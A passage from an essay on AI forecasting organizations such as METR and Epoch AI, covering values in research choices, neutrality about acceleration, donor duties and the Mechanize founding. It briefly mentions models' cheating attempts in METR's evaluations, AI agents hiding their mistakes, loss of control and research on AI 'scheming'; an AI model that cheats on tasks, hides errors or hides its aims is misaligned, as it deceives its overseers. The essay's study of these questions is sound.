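The conclusion was still useful. Without it, readers would have had to interpret figures ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 themselves, and most know much less about the model than METR does. METR could have kept the conclusion and added a rough probability, or said how likely the danger would have to be before it issued a warning.

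Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because OpenAI supplied some of the evidence privately. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Betz's remedy works less well under such agreements, since an organization can't spell out every uncertainty if some details are confidential.

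### Choosing what to measure

METR mostly tested what Sol could do, rather than its alignment (whether its aims and behavior are what people intend). METR said it did this because capability is currently the more important limit on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. That reason is partly a factual claim, but it also reflects METR's concern with catastrophe. A labor economist with the same access might have tested whether Sol could do an accountant's job.

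Hedging can't remove the effect of choosing what to study. It can help readers judge how far to trust a result, but it can't show what the organization would have found if it had studied something else. For example, METR's time horizons suggest rapid progress, while its trial with developers suggests that users can overrate AI tools. Both findings can be accurate, but someone who read only one of them would get a lopsided picture.

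Philosophers on both sides of the debate accept that values help determine what scientists study. Rudner thought this was too weak a basis for his argument, because opponents could say that scientists choose a problem before the scientific method begins. Douglas considers the choice of problem a legitimate place for values, and Betz says that values can play this role without undermining his ideal. This concession matters much more for a forecasting organization than for a philosopher defending the scientific method, because the organization influences public debate largely through what it chooses to count.

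An organization that is neutral about acceleration must still decide how much a project would improve public understanding, which depends on what questions it thinks the public most needs answered. With money for one study, it might have to choose between tracking data centers, counting the jobs lost to AI and testing how often AI agents hide their mistakes. Epoch AI's decision not to discuss risk publicly is also a judgment about what people need to hear. None of this shows that anyone's numbers are biased, but an organization can't claim that its work as a whole is free of values just because each number is accurate.

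### Separating data from interpretation

Jeffrey's reply suggests a division of labor. One body would publish estimates, and others with declared aims would recommend what to do about them, just as the scientist in his example gives a probability to the physician and the veterinarian. Something like this already happens when the AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on METR's time horizons and then makes recommendations to policymakers.

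Roger Pielke gives useful names to such roles in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions for people making decisions. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow their choices, often to one. An "honest broker" clarifies the available options and sometimes adds new ones, much as a travel website lists flights without telling anyone where to go. Pielke thinks a healthy democracy needs all of these roles, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents advocacy as if it were only science.

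Epoch AI is mostly a science arbiter, though it moves closer to honest brokering when it spells out the effects of a proposed law. The AI Futures Project is an open advocate. METR is harder to place because it answers factual questions to serve a safety mission, but it states that mission openly, so it is not a stealth advocate.

*Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, describes the honest broker as having "no stake or stated interest in the outcome". Hardly any AI forecasting organization could meet that standard. METR has a stated interest in avoiding catastrophe, and Epoch AI owns AI stocks. It is more realistic to require organizations to declare their interests and publish enough for people with other interests to redo the analysis. For METR, that would mean releasing the cheating attempts where confidentiality and test security allow, so that others could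 apply their own definition of cheating.

People who interpret forecasts also have obligations. Rudner proposed that objectivity should include being precise about one's value judgments, so an advocate who says a capability is near enough to justify a new law should say how probable it is and which mistake they most want to avoid. There should also be interpreters with different aims. Pielke says honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary when advocacy groups together cover the available choices, and advocates with opposed aims already use Epoch AI's data.

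Where brokers are necessary, Pielke thinks committees do the job best, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers, because one person rarely knows enough or sees an issue from every side. A small nonprofit can supply such a committee with data but would struggle to replace it. The committee would also need a way to request new measurements, or to pay someone else to make them, because a government worried about job losses can't learn much about them from a database of chips, however neutral its maintainers are.

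## Why might a forecasting organization owe loyalty to a safety mission?

Even philosophers who want to keep values out of scientific results mostly let them guide the choice of what to study. Epoch AI's critics think that reducing existential risk should be one of those values. The best argument for this goes as follows:

1. Some research on AI progress helps developers and investors as well as the public.
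2. That help brings advanced AI forward.
3. Bringing advanced AI forward raises existential risk.
4. So an organization that ignores this cost will accept some projects that anyone trying to reduce risk would turn down.

If a study made a catastrophe more likely, the researchers would have a reason to drop it, whoever funded it. Taking donors' money might create further duties, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

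### How much does the research speed AI up?

Epoch AI thinks its research on scaling laws may help developers, as may FrontierMath and its studies of what limits the growth of AI systems, according to its *Support Us*. Scaling laws are formulas for how models improve with more computation and data. Companies notice the research too. A supporter quoted in Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI* was pleased that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had Epoch AI graphs in a slide deck, because it suggested that Epoch AI was reaching important decision-makers. Someone who wants AI slowed could find the same slide deck worrying.

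It is much less clear that any of this speeds up AI development noticeably. A commenter on *Announcing Epoch*, Epoch AI's 2022 launch post, argued that big companies already had such strong incentives to invest that talk about scaling would hardly influence them, though the commenter still thought the organization should consider how its work could do harm. The argument about incentives seems right for a chart of past trends, but less so for a benchmark, which developers can use to find their models' weaknesses.

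Even a benchmark should be judged by the difference it makes. If OpenAI would otherwise have built its own similar mathematics test, turning down FrontierMath would have delayed OpenAI very little and left the public knowing less.

### Would faster AI be worse?

Some people don't think accelerating AI is bad. Matthew Barnett, who left Epoch AI to help found Mechanize, argued in a comment on *casebash's Shortform* that faster AI would bring people alive today large medical, technological and economic benefits, without predictable long-term harms big enough to outweigh them. He would think so even if he expected a "software singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster.

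Sevilla is less confident. He has said he favors slightly faster development, partly so that his parents and friends can benefit, but feels very nervous about this. He has also put the chance that AI will be bad for humans overall at 15%. He worries more about AI concentrating power and wealth than about a violent takeover.

A rough calculation shows what is at issue. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay would cost 30 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If only people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

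$$\frac{30\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}} \approx 0.4\%.$$

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% should want a year's delay if they think the extra safety research would bring the risk down to 19%. But anyone who thinks the extra year would make no difference should want AI sooner, however high the risk is.

Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger. One critic of Sevilla claimed that his support for faster AI would be unjustified even if the chance of doom were one in a million, unless people not yet born count for almost nothing. On the numbers above, and assuming a year's delay would remove the whole risk, the critic is right if extinction would prevent more than 30 trillion future lives. That is about 230,000 years of births at today's rate, which many people who worry about existential risk would consider a modest estimate. But a year's delay probably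 wouldn't remove the whole risk. Sevilla also rejects the trade itself, saying he won't endanger the current generation for a small improvement in AI's long-term prospects.

Epoch AI's staff are split on whether advancing AI is good, but their opposing views cancel out only if they are equally strong. Suppose half the staff think that bringing AI forward by a month does 10 units of harm, and the other half think it does 1 unit of good. The average is 4.5 units of harm per month, so an organization that gave both halves equal weight would still treat acceleration as harmful and set $\lambda$ at 4.5 in the formula from the first section. Disagreement among the staff is a good reason to be unsure about $\lambda$, but little reason to set it to zero.

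A project that speeds up AI can still reduce risk by teaching people something useful. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing information about what AI systems can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts investment. He supported sharing evaluation tasks and results, and even details of agent design that might slightly improve on the state of the art. But he was ambivalent about the overall effect of better agents, and he strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately speeding up their development as a way to improve safety.

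Christiano's position shows that a person can see acceleration as a downside and still support much of Epoch AI's work. To show that Epoch AI should have declined a particular project, a critic would need to argue that the project sped up AI meaningfully, that this was bad, and that the public learned too little to make up for it.

### Claybrough's challenge to Epoch AI

Jonathan Claybrough put the argument to Epoch AI in an online forum in early 2025. He complained that it was showing investors and policymakers which bottlenecks to work around, and building benchmarks for developers to optimize for, without using its platform to say that AI was dangerous. He was particularly bothered by a recent podcast episode in which Epoch AI's staff talked at length about AI replacing human workers within 5 to 10 years and, as he heard it, didn't even hint at the risks. He asked whether Epoch AI was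 increasing or reducing existential risk on balance. He also suggested some charitable explanations, including that it was waiting for a better opportunity to speak.

Sevilla replied in a personal capacity and warned that other managers might not endorse everything he said. He said that management had chosen not to discuss risk publicly or work publicly on measuring it because the staff disagreed too much to write from a consensus, talk of risk would alienate skeptics, and the evidence fell short of what Epoch AI was comfortable writing about. He also acknowledged that FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training (splitting the training of a model across many machines) might speed up AI. He wrote that Epoch AI was willing to accept this because reliable evidence would improve debate and decisions elsewhere.

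Claybrough probably wrote his post between mid-January and 28 March 2025, before Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize. He tagged Sevilla, Besiroglu and Erdil, saying they had appeared on the podcast. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* (2025), all three were on its first episode, in mid-January. The next episode, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), came out on 28 March and featured only Erdil and Barnett, and Epoch AI lists no episodes in between. A later reader called the post "extremely prescient", but Claybrough was objecting to Epoch AI's own projects and public statements, which someone could find defensible while disapproving of Mechanize, or the reverse.

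### Is silence about risk neutral?

Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, defended Epoch AI. He thought its podcast was mostly for insiders who already knew the arguments about risk, so a warning was unlikely to change many minds. He also thought it would be "annoying and preachy" for everyone worried about AI to mention the danger in everything they made.

Another commenter agreed that Epoch AI didn't need to raise the subject in every episode. But they thought it would be weird never to mention it, because listeners would infer that these well-informed people weren't very worried, and might stop worrying themselves. Someone else replied that plenty of other well-informed people are publicly worried, and that when experts visibly disagree, people have a reason to look into the question themselves.

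Silence can mislead a listener, depending on why she thinks the speakers are silent. Suppose she starts out thinking they are equally likely to be worried or unworried about AI. She expects worried people to mention the danger in 80% of long conversations about AI's future, and unworried people in 20%. After a conversation with no mention of danger, she should put the chance that these speakers are worried at 20%. But if she knows that Epoch AI avoids the subject by policy, she can't infer anything from the silence and should stay at 50%.

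Epoch AI's silence is therefore neutral only for people who know about the policy. Sevilla explained the policy in a forum reply, which most of the podcast's listeners presumably never saw. Epoch AI could fix much of the problem by telling listeners that it doesn't discuss catastrophic risk and that its staff disagree about that risk.

This would solve only part of the problem, though, because one of Sevilla's reasons for staying silent was that the evidence about risk was too weak. That is a judgment about risk, and people who infer it from Epoch AI's silence are correct. Staying silent to avoid alienating skeptics isn't neutral in its effects either, because it lets skeptics influence what everyone else hears.

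Nanda may well be right about who listens to the podcast, but Epoch AI also has readers in governments and investment firms. They wouldn't expect a warning about catastrophe in a database of AI chips, and its absence won't mislead them. The omission matters more when Epoch AI discusses the future of work or the economy, because the possibility of catastrophe directly affects the forecast.

Sevilla pointed out that the podcast had touched on the subject toward the end, when the speakers discussed the possibility that biological humans would own a shrinking share of the economy. Epoch AI had studied this possibility and had moderate confidence in it, and it was compatible with either an AI takeover or a peaceful transition. Sevilla preferred abstractions like this to stories in which he had less confidence. That is a reasonable standard for a forecast, but a listener could easily think only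 of the peaceful version.

Epoch AI could have reported its employees' disagreement about risk. On the March episode, Erdil and Barnett argued about when AGI would arrive without pretending that Epoch AI had a single timeline. A worried employee and a skeptical one could discuss risk in the same way, each giving a probability and defending it. This would answer Sevilla's concern about consensus and give skeptics less reason to feel that Epoch AI was lecturing them.

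Some of the people Sevilla dealt with hoped that Epoch AI would gain influence and then use it to warn the public about AI. Sevilla refused, saying that people should expect Epoch AI to discuss risk roughly as much as it already did, even as its influence grew. It might say more if it gathered more evidence or developed better tools for discussing the subject.

He was right to refuse. Under that plan, Epoch AI would win trust by appearing to have no agenda while secretly intending to use that trust to advance one. This is close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy, except that the advocacy comes later. The plan would also be fragile, because anyone who learned of it would have reason to doubt both the earlier data and the eventual warning. If Epoch AI's managers thought the public needed a warning, giving it now would be more honest.

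### How METR and the AI Futures Project pursue a safety mission

METR's mission strongly affects what it measures. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes said that METR starts with a "threat model", a specific account of how AI could cause harm, and then looks for the experiment that would reveal the most about it. She contrasted this with ordinary machine learning benchmarks, which needn't be designed around any particular danger. METR's decision to concentrate on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities followed the same reasoning.

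Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that METR mostly develops tests for dangerous capabilities, with a focus on autonomous agents and the automation of AI research. His policy team studies how to use the results. One common proposal is to set thresholds that trigger security requirements. For example, a developer might promise to protect a model against theft by a foreign government if the model can do a certain share of AI research by itself.

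METR can still publish work that developers might use. Companies can compete over its time horizons, and one reader of Christiano's essay worried that they would compete on METR's tests. The reader suggested publishing only the best score on each task across all models, without saying which model achieved it. The public would still learn what AI can do and companies couldn't advertise their rank, but regulators couldn't tell which company had the most dangerous model. METR publishes time horizons for named models, so it evidently hasn't adopted this idea for its best-known measurement.

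METR's researchers also publish caveats that make their results less alarming, which an organization that wanted to frighten people would have little reason to do. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Thomas Kwa of METR warned against reading too much into time horizons. He said there was "no right answer" as to whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, because METR has no tasks in which an AI works with a person over several exchanges. He also pointed out that the AI Futures Project's model is very sensitive to how quickly the growth of time horizons speeds up. This depends on a parameter with little data behind it, and changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

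The AI Futures Project's mission has more influence on how it communicates. The project wrote *AI 2027* as a story to give people a vivid sense of what living through rapid AI progress might be like, according to a video summary that 80,000 Hours played on its podcast. About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, far more than would read a technical report on timelines.

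*AI 2027* tries to let its forecast determine the plot. In the ending where the race continues, each step is what seemed most likely to happen next. But a story has to commit to particular dates and events, and the more it includes, the less likely they are to all come true. Readers tend to remember the story and forget how uncertain it was. *AI 2027* can be written in good faith and still leave many people more confident about the dates than the project's own model justifies.

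### A weak duty and a strong one

Loyalty to a safety mission could mean either of two duties for a forecasting organization. The weaker duty would require it to decline projects whose main effect is to speed up AI, while the stronger would require it to present its findings in whatever way reduces risk.

| Situation | Neutral about acceleration | Weak duty | Strong duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and investors would both learn a lot from a count of AI chips | Do the count | Do the count | Do it if publishing it would reduce risk |
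| A benchmark would inform the public a little and help developers a lot | Build it if the purpose is to inform | Decline | Decline |
| A finished study finds that AI progress has slowed | Publish it | Publish it | Play it down if governments might relax |
| Reasonable methods give a time horizon of anywhere from 10 to 100 hours | Report the range | Report the range | Stress the figure that would make people more careful |

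The strong duty conflicts with neutral reporting because the organization would choose what to emphasize based on how people will react rather than on the evidence. Even if it never published a false number, it would mislead readers by stressing the high end of its range whenever that was useful, and they couldn't correct for the slant without knowing the organization's goal.

The strong duty is also very hard to follow. A frightening estimate might persuade governments to regulate AI or companies to race. To decide how to present it, forecasters would have to predict how both will respond to their wording, which is probably harder than estimating a time horizon.

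An organization that follows the weak duty gives up neutrality about acceleration, but it can still report neutrally. When it turns down a benchmark, it has no result to hide, and it can publish everything it finds in the projects it accepts. Claybrough's separate request that Epoch AI talk about risk doesn't conflict with neutral reporting either.

In practice, the weak duty is closer to Epoch AI's current rule than the debate over them suggests. Under either, Epoch AI should decline work meant only to help a developer. The two rules differ when a project is meant to inform the public but mostly helps developers. FrontierMath could be acceptable or unacceptable under the weak duty, depending on how much the public learned from it and what OpenAI would have done without it. The distributed training paper looks harder to defend because fewer people outside AI companies can use it, though it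 could still help a regulator work out whether developers can get around limits on large data centers.

The weak duty could still distort the overall picture if an organization used it carelessly. Suppose it ran a small pilot study, saw that the results would excite investors, and then canceled the full study to avoid speeding up AI. It would be suppressing a finding, even though it could call the decision a choice of projects. To avoid this, it would have to decide whether to pursue a study before seeing any results, and publish the rule it used so people would know what kinds of research were missing.

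## What do safety funders expect, and what do the organizations they fund owe them?

An organization that takes money from safety donors may owe them something beyond avoiding harm. When several Epoch AI employees left to start Mechanize, some critics said they had betrayed Epoch AI's safety donors. Whether they did depends on what the donors paid for and what Epoch AI told them.

### Where the money comes from

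Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Among those with a published amount, about 96% of the money came from Coefficient Giving.

| Date on Epoch AI's list | Coefficient Giving's grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
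| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The nine grants total about $47.8 million, including about $26.1 million in 2026. Epoch AI's other funding sources are much smaller or of unknown size.

| Source | Details | Amount |
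|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | One gift from Tallinn in 2025, two grants from the fund in 2026 | $1,246,000 |
| Other listed donors | Five individuals and foundations with published amounts, plus Schmidt Sciences | $965,000, not counting Schmidt Sciences |
| AI companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, mostly for benchmarks and model evaluations | Not published |
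| Investors | Bridgewater for consultations, Sequoia for research on trends in reinforcement learning | Not published |
| Governments | Two British bodies and the EU AI Office, mostly for consultations | Not published |
| Epoch AI's own investments | AI and semiconductor stocks in a diversified portfolio | Not published |

A donor who wants AI slowed down presumably doesn't want to subsidize research for an investment firm. Epoch AI tries to prevent this by charging at least as much as industry consultants do, and it spends any profit mainly on public research. But outsiders can't check the prices or tell how much losing a client would hurt Epoch AI.

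Epoch AI's stocks raise a different problem, because people might go easy on companies they profit from. Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, has a rule against this. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) bars staff from owning AI funds or individual stocks in companies they cover, though they may own broader index funds. The two policies aren't strictly comparable, since Transformer's rule covers employees' savings, while Epoch AI has disclosed how it invests its own money. But the worry applies at least as much to an organization that scores those companies' models. Epoch AI could ease it by publishing the size of its holdings.

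### What the funders said they wanted

Coefficient Giving's public descriptions of its earlier grants, written when it was called Open Philanthropy, are only a few sentences long. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) describes Epoch AI as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI, and places the grant in the funder's program on potential risks from advanced AI. For the April 2023 grant, Open Philanthropy added that the research would help people understand the pace of AI progress and forecast its economic impacts. *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* places the small February 2023 grant in the same program.

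The $4.1 million grant has a similar description, but its date is uncertain. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) gives February 2025 and says the money was for two years. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it pays for many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends.)

The $70,000 grant for FrontierMath has the most specific purpose. According to the description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, Epoch AI planned to hold a tournament for mathematicians to provide a human baseline for AI models' scores. The grant also paid for testing whether the benchmark fully captured what models could do.

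None of these descriptions includes a request for Epoch AI to slow AI down, avoid speeding it up, or warn anyone about it. A grant agreement or private conversation could have included such a condition, but no critic has produced one. The program a grant falls under shows why the funder paid, which may differ from what it asked for. For example, a hospital buys thermometers to make its patients healthier, but the manufacturer promises only that they are accurate.

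The Survival and Flourishing Fund's motives are harder to infer. According to a copy of its website on Longterm Wiki, Tallinn's priorities guide the fund, but independent assessors recommend its grants and may recommend some outside those priorities. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says the fund hopes grants in its main track will together support fairness, freedom and other values essential to humanity's survival. These aims are broad enough to cover a neutral data provider, so a grant from the fund doesn't show that Tallinn has changed his mind about speed limits for AI.

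### What Epoch AI told donors

*Announcing Epoch* said in June 2022 that the new organization would support "AI strategy" and improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The organization hoped to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. The announcement didn't promise to reduce existential risk, but it named Coefficient Giving as a close collaborator. Sevilla also said later that he had helped start Epoch AI partly to get evidence about the risks.

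In its first impact report, Epoch AI asked for $6.07 million to cover the two years to September 2025. In the version for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, Epoch said it wanted to enable better governance, partly by studying which "levers" could influence AI progress. A reader worried about AI could easily have taken this to mean levers for slowing progress, but it could equally have meant levers for speeding it up.

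Epoch AI then began to describe its purpose more broadly. Its *2023 Impact Report* calls it an institute "investigating the trajectory" of AI. Its Every.org fundraising page, *Epoch AI*, asks for general support to inform policymakers, industry leaders and society. By June 2025, Epoch AI counted AI developers among its audience and had declared itself neutral on whether advancing AI is good.

The product changed much less. In 2022 Epoch AI offered donors data on AI, trend analysis and forecasts, and it was still producing all three in 2025. It did not promise in any of these statements to slow AI down.

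Epoch AI's biggest change may have been in how it handled potentially harmful projects. In a discussion of the 2022 launch, a team member recalled at least three occasions when Epoch AI had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. In the 2025 statement, Epoch AI accepts projects that advance AI if their main purpose is to inform the public. The two positions are compatible if the earlier worries were about something other than acceleration, such as helping someone misuse AI. If they were about acceleration, Epoch AI had abandoned a form of the weak duty, and a donor who had liked its caution would have wanted to know about the change.

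### Did Mechanize's founders betray the donors?

One prominent critic publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" for helping to found Mechanize. A more careful version of the accusation goes as follows:

1. Donors paid Epoch AI to study AI progress because they wanted AI to be safer.
2. That money gave Mechanize's founders knowledge, skills and a reputation.
3. They used these to start a company that speeds AI up, which the donors think makes it more dangerous.
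4. Using a gift to do the opposite of what the giver wanted is a betrayal.

A critic who made this argument originally wrote that the donors wanted to slow AI down. Chris Leong, another of Mechanize's critics, replied that they more likely wanted to understand AI's capabilities without accidentally advancing them, and the first critic corrected the claim. The correction weakens the argument, because a company that sped AI up would undo a slowdown the donors had paid for, but it wouldn't take away understanding they had paid for, although they may be angry about the side effect.

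Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI. He said Mechanize had separate funding and didn't plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. As far as he knew, there was nothing about slowing AI down in the grant that had supported him, and he thought it was absurd to expect him to follow former funders' preferences forever.

Leong objected that "meaningfully" left a lot of room for interpretation. The other critic thought what Barnett had learned about AI trends must have helped him decide he could profit from the company. It probably did, but Epoch AI publishes most of its work, as its donors paid it to do, so anyone could have learned much of the same thing for free. If using Epoch AI's findings to speed up AI betrays those donors, then Epoch AI made that betrayal possible whenever it published something a developer could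 use.

The founders' skills and reputation are a better basis for complaint, since Epoch AI didn't give those to everyone. One commenter imagined a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental group, learning the job and building a reputation at the group's expense, and then takes a lucrative position with a timber company. Many people would call that lawyer a sellout. The commenter argued that society recognizes a temporary duty not to switch sides, regardless of the grant agreement's terms, though they probably wouldn't have found Barnett in breach of it.

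The comparison depends on whether Epoch AI had a side, as an environmental group does when it opposes the timber company. Epoch AI exists to inform people, so Mechanize's founders may be more like government statisticians who join a hedge fund. It would be improper for the statisticians to take unpublished data with them, but nobody would say they had betrayed taxpayers merely by making money from what they knew about the economy.

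The accusation is somewhat stronger against Besiroglu than against Barnett, who was an employee. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI and co-wrote the launch post, so he shared responsibility for what it led donors to expect. The first critic similarly put more of the blame on Epoch AI's founders, for either misrepresenting themselves or hiring badly. But the launch post promised research, and Besiroglu delivered it. He and Erdil, another founder of Mechanize, wrote a 2022 paper on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers get more out of the same computation.

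Barnett goes too far if he means that only an explicit condition can create an obligation to a funder. An organization can mislead donors without promising anything, for example by letting them believe it shares their goals when it knows it doesn't. Epoch AI raised money from effective altruists and recruited among them as late as December 2024, and one commenter thought it was reasonable for them to assume that Epoch shared some of their views on AI safety. But Coefficient Giving had worked closely with Epoch from the beginning, and one of Coefficient Giving's researchers advised Epoch, so it is hard to believe that the funder seriously misunderstood what it was funding.

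### When would donors be owed their money back?

Another commenter raised a harder case, in which an organization honestly changes its mind while still spending a grant. Epoch AI was raising money in early 2023 for work that would last until September 2025. Donors might not have given so much in advance if they had known how its views would change. The commenter suggested that in such a case the organization might have to return the unspent money or give it to a charity closer to the donors' aims.

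The commenter's clearest example was a progressive advocacy group that becomes moderate while it still has money from progressive donors. It shouldn't spend that money promoting its new politics. Someone else asked whether, by the same reasoning, 80,000 Hours should repay donors because it had decided to focus on AI. That case is easier if the main funder supports the change, because a donor who agrees to a new use for a gift has no grounds for complaint.

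A reasonable rule is that an organization owes money back when four things are true:

- It gave donors a particular reason to give, or knowingly let them rely on one.
- It has dropped that reason.
- It still has some of their money.
- They object to the change once they know about it.

The organization should tell donors about the change whether or not it owes them anything else, since they can't object to a change they don't know about. If it deceived them from the start, it may also owe them the money it has already spent.

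Epoch AI may well have had a lot of unspent money when it declared itself neutral in June 2025. If it spent the two-year, $4.1 million grant evenly from April 2024, it had about $1.7 million left. If it instead started spending in February 2025, the date Good Ventures gives for the grant, it had about $3.4 million left. It had also received another $8.5 million in April 2025, most of which it presumably hadn't spent.

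But the other conditions are much less clearly met. Epoch AI offered donors information about AI and kept providing it. It was cautious about harmful projects early on, but the team member mentioned this in a discussion, not as a reason to donate. There was also no obvious day when Epoch AI changed its mind. Sevilla said he had become more skeptical of risk over about two years and had tried to be open about it, though he changed his mind too often to announce every update. His personal views also weren't Epoch AI's official position.

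Coefficient Giving has shown no sign of objecting, so based on the public evidence, Epoch AI didn't owe it a refund. A grant agreement or an old email in which Epoch AI promised to avoid accelerating AI would change that conclusion.

Smaller donors had less opportunity to find out what was happening. Someone who gave $500 after reading the 2023 appeal probably wasn't in regular contact with Epoch AI's management. Even if Epoch AI didn't owe these donors a refund, it should have written to them about its position on acceleration and offered to return or pass on any recent gift it hadn't spent. The offer would have cost little, and donors would have found it easier to accept than to argue about what everyone had understood in 2023.

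Funders could avoid the problem by making shorter grants, but this would give them more power over the organizations they support. An organization that has to ask for money every six months will be reluctant to publish something its funder dislikes. Long grants protect editorial independence but make it more likely that views will change before the money runs out. Because AI changes quickly, it would make sense to combine a long grant with a duty to report any major change of purpose, and to agree in advance on what would then happen to the remaining money.

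### Why a safety funder might want a neutral forecaster

According to Sevilla, Coefficient Giving funded Epoch AI mainly to get evidence for its own models of AI. He said two senior people at Coefficient Giving particularly praised Epoch AI's paper on algorithmic progress because it fed directly into those models. They also wanted clear evidence on questions that matter for policy, such as whether AI could start rapidly improving its own software. Sevilla said Epoch AI had complete editorial control and had rejected topics that the funder's staff suggested.

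This is only the recipient's account, but it fits the funder's other spending. Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to find new considerations that could change its views on AI timelines and risk. The winners included Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI soon. In a call for research on measuring AI capabilities, Open Philanthropy noted that experts disagree significantly about what future language models will be able to do.

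A funder that is unsure about AI has a selfish reason to want unslanted reports. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast, and would move money into urgent work if that rose above 50%. (These numbers are invented.) A neutral forecaster reports "fast" 80% of the time when progress will be fast and 20% of the time when it won't. After such a report, the funder should think the chance is

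$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%,$$

so it moves the money. Now suppose that a forecaster who wants to encourage caution reports "fast" 95% of the time when progress will be fast and 60% of the time when it won't. The same report now raises the chance to only about 40%. A funder that knows about the slant will keep its money where it is whatever the forecaster reports, so the research is useless for this decision. A funder that doesn't know about the slant will move the money when it shouldn't.

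This is a good reason to fund neutral reporting, but METR reports neutrally and has a safety mission. An organization that is neutral about acceleration has to offer the funder something more, perhaps colleagues who will challenge a worried forecaster's assumptions, or access to clients who would avoid a safety group. These benefits seem real, but a funder would have to weigh them against any acceleration the research causes.

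One donor who backed Epoch AI through Manifund worried that its work might persuade more people to race, or show those already racing that they were behind. But the donor thought that most people already believed AI was a big deal, and that leading AI companies already knew enough that Epoch AI would add little. Better information might even calm whoever is leading the race, as it could have done during the Cold War, when Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union while they were ahead. The donor gave only a token amount because funding Epoch AI wasn't their specialty, but encouraged others to give more.

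Large funders can also pay different organizations to do different things, so one that already supports advocates doesn't need its data provider to advocate too. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, for example, invites work on policy, law and international coordination that would reduce catastrophic risks.

Sevilla's account doesn't settle whether Epoch AI is fully independent, though. Coefficient Giving provides so much of Epoch AI's donated money that it could influence the organization just by not renewing a grant. Even without a threat, researchers who hear that senior people at their main funder loved one paper will be tempted to write another like it. General support protects independence better than a grant for one project, and clients' fees help too, although a client can also apply pressure.

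### What the 2026 grants show

Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI in October 2026 exceeded its total grants to the organization from 2022 through 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also made its first listed grants to Epoch AI in 2026. Both funders very likely knew about the argument over Mechanize and Epoch AI's declaration of neutrality. These grants are evidence against Leong's warning that Mechanize would damage trust and make it harder for funders to support forecasting organizations whose staff hold different views about AI, since Epoch AI should have been one of the first organizations affected.

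This is strong evidence against the prediction for Epoch AI, but weak evidence about newer organizations. Epoch AI had already done four years of popular work, so a funder might forgive Epoch AI and still refuse to fund an unknown group with similarly mixed views.

The grants also don't prove that funders approve of neutrality about acceleration. Coefficient Giving may dislike the policy but think nobody else can supply the data, or it may just have more money to give away. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, about seven times the size of Epoch AI's October grant. Epoch AI's list doesn't show how long the new money has to last. The $22.7 million would be a large increase in annual support if spread over two years, but less than $6 million a year if spread over four.

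The two funders aren't entirely independent of each other either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund credits Moskovitz as well as Tallinn for some of its 2026 grants, and Moskovitz's fortune also funds much of Coefficient Giving's spending.

The type of grant is more informative than its size. In March, Coefficient Giving funded a specific Epoch AI project, the data center tracker. In October it gave general support, which Epoch AI can spend on any of its work, including benchmarks that might help developers. If Coefficient Giving had objected to some of that work, it could have funded only the projects it liked. It is evidently willing to accept that its money might help developers, but it might object to a particular benchmark that clearly sped AI up.

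## How should an organization handle staff who disagree about AI risk?

Coefficient Giving kept funding Epoch AI's work after the founders of Mechanize left, but Epoch AI's managers still had to decide whether to keep hiring people like them. Staff who disagree about AI may produce better forecasts together, but some may later use their experience in ways their former colleagues consider dangerous.

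### Where Epoch AI's people went

Two of Epoch AI's co-founders left to do nearly opposite things. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, which works on AI governance, controlling AI systems, and "scheming", in which an AI hides its real aims from people. Tamay Besiroglu, who was also Epoch AI's associate director, started Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize announced in April 2025 that its goal was "the full automation of the economy".

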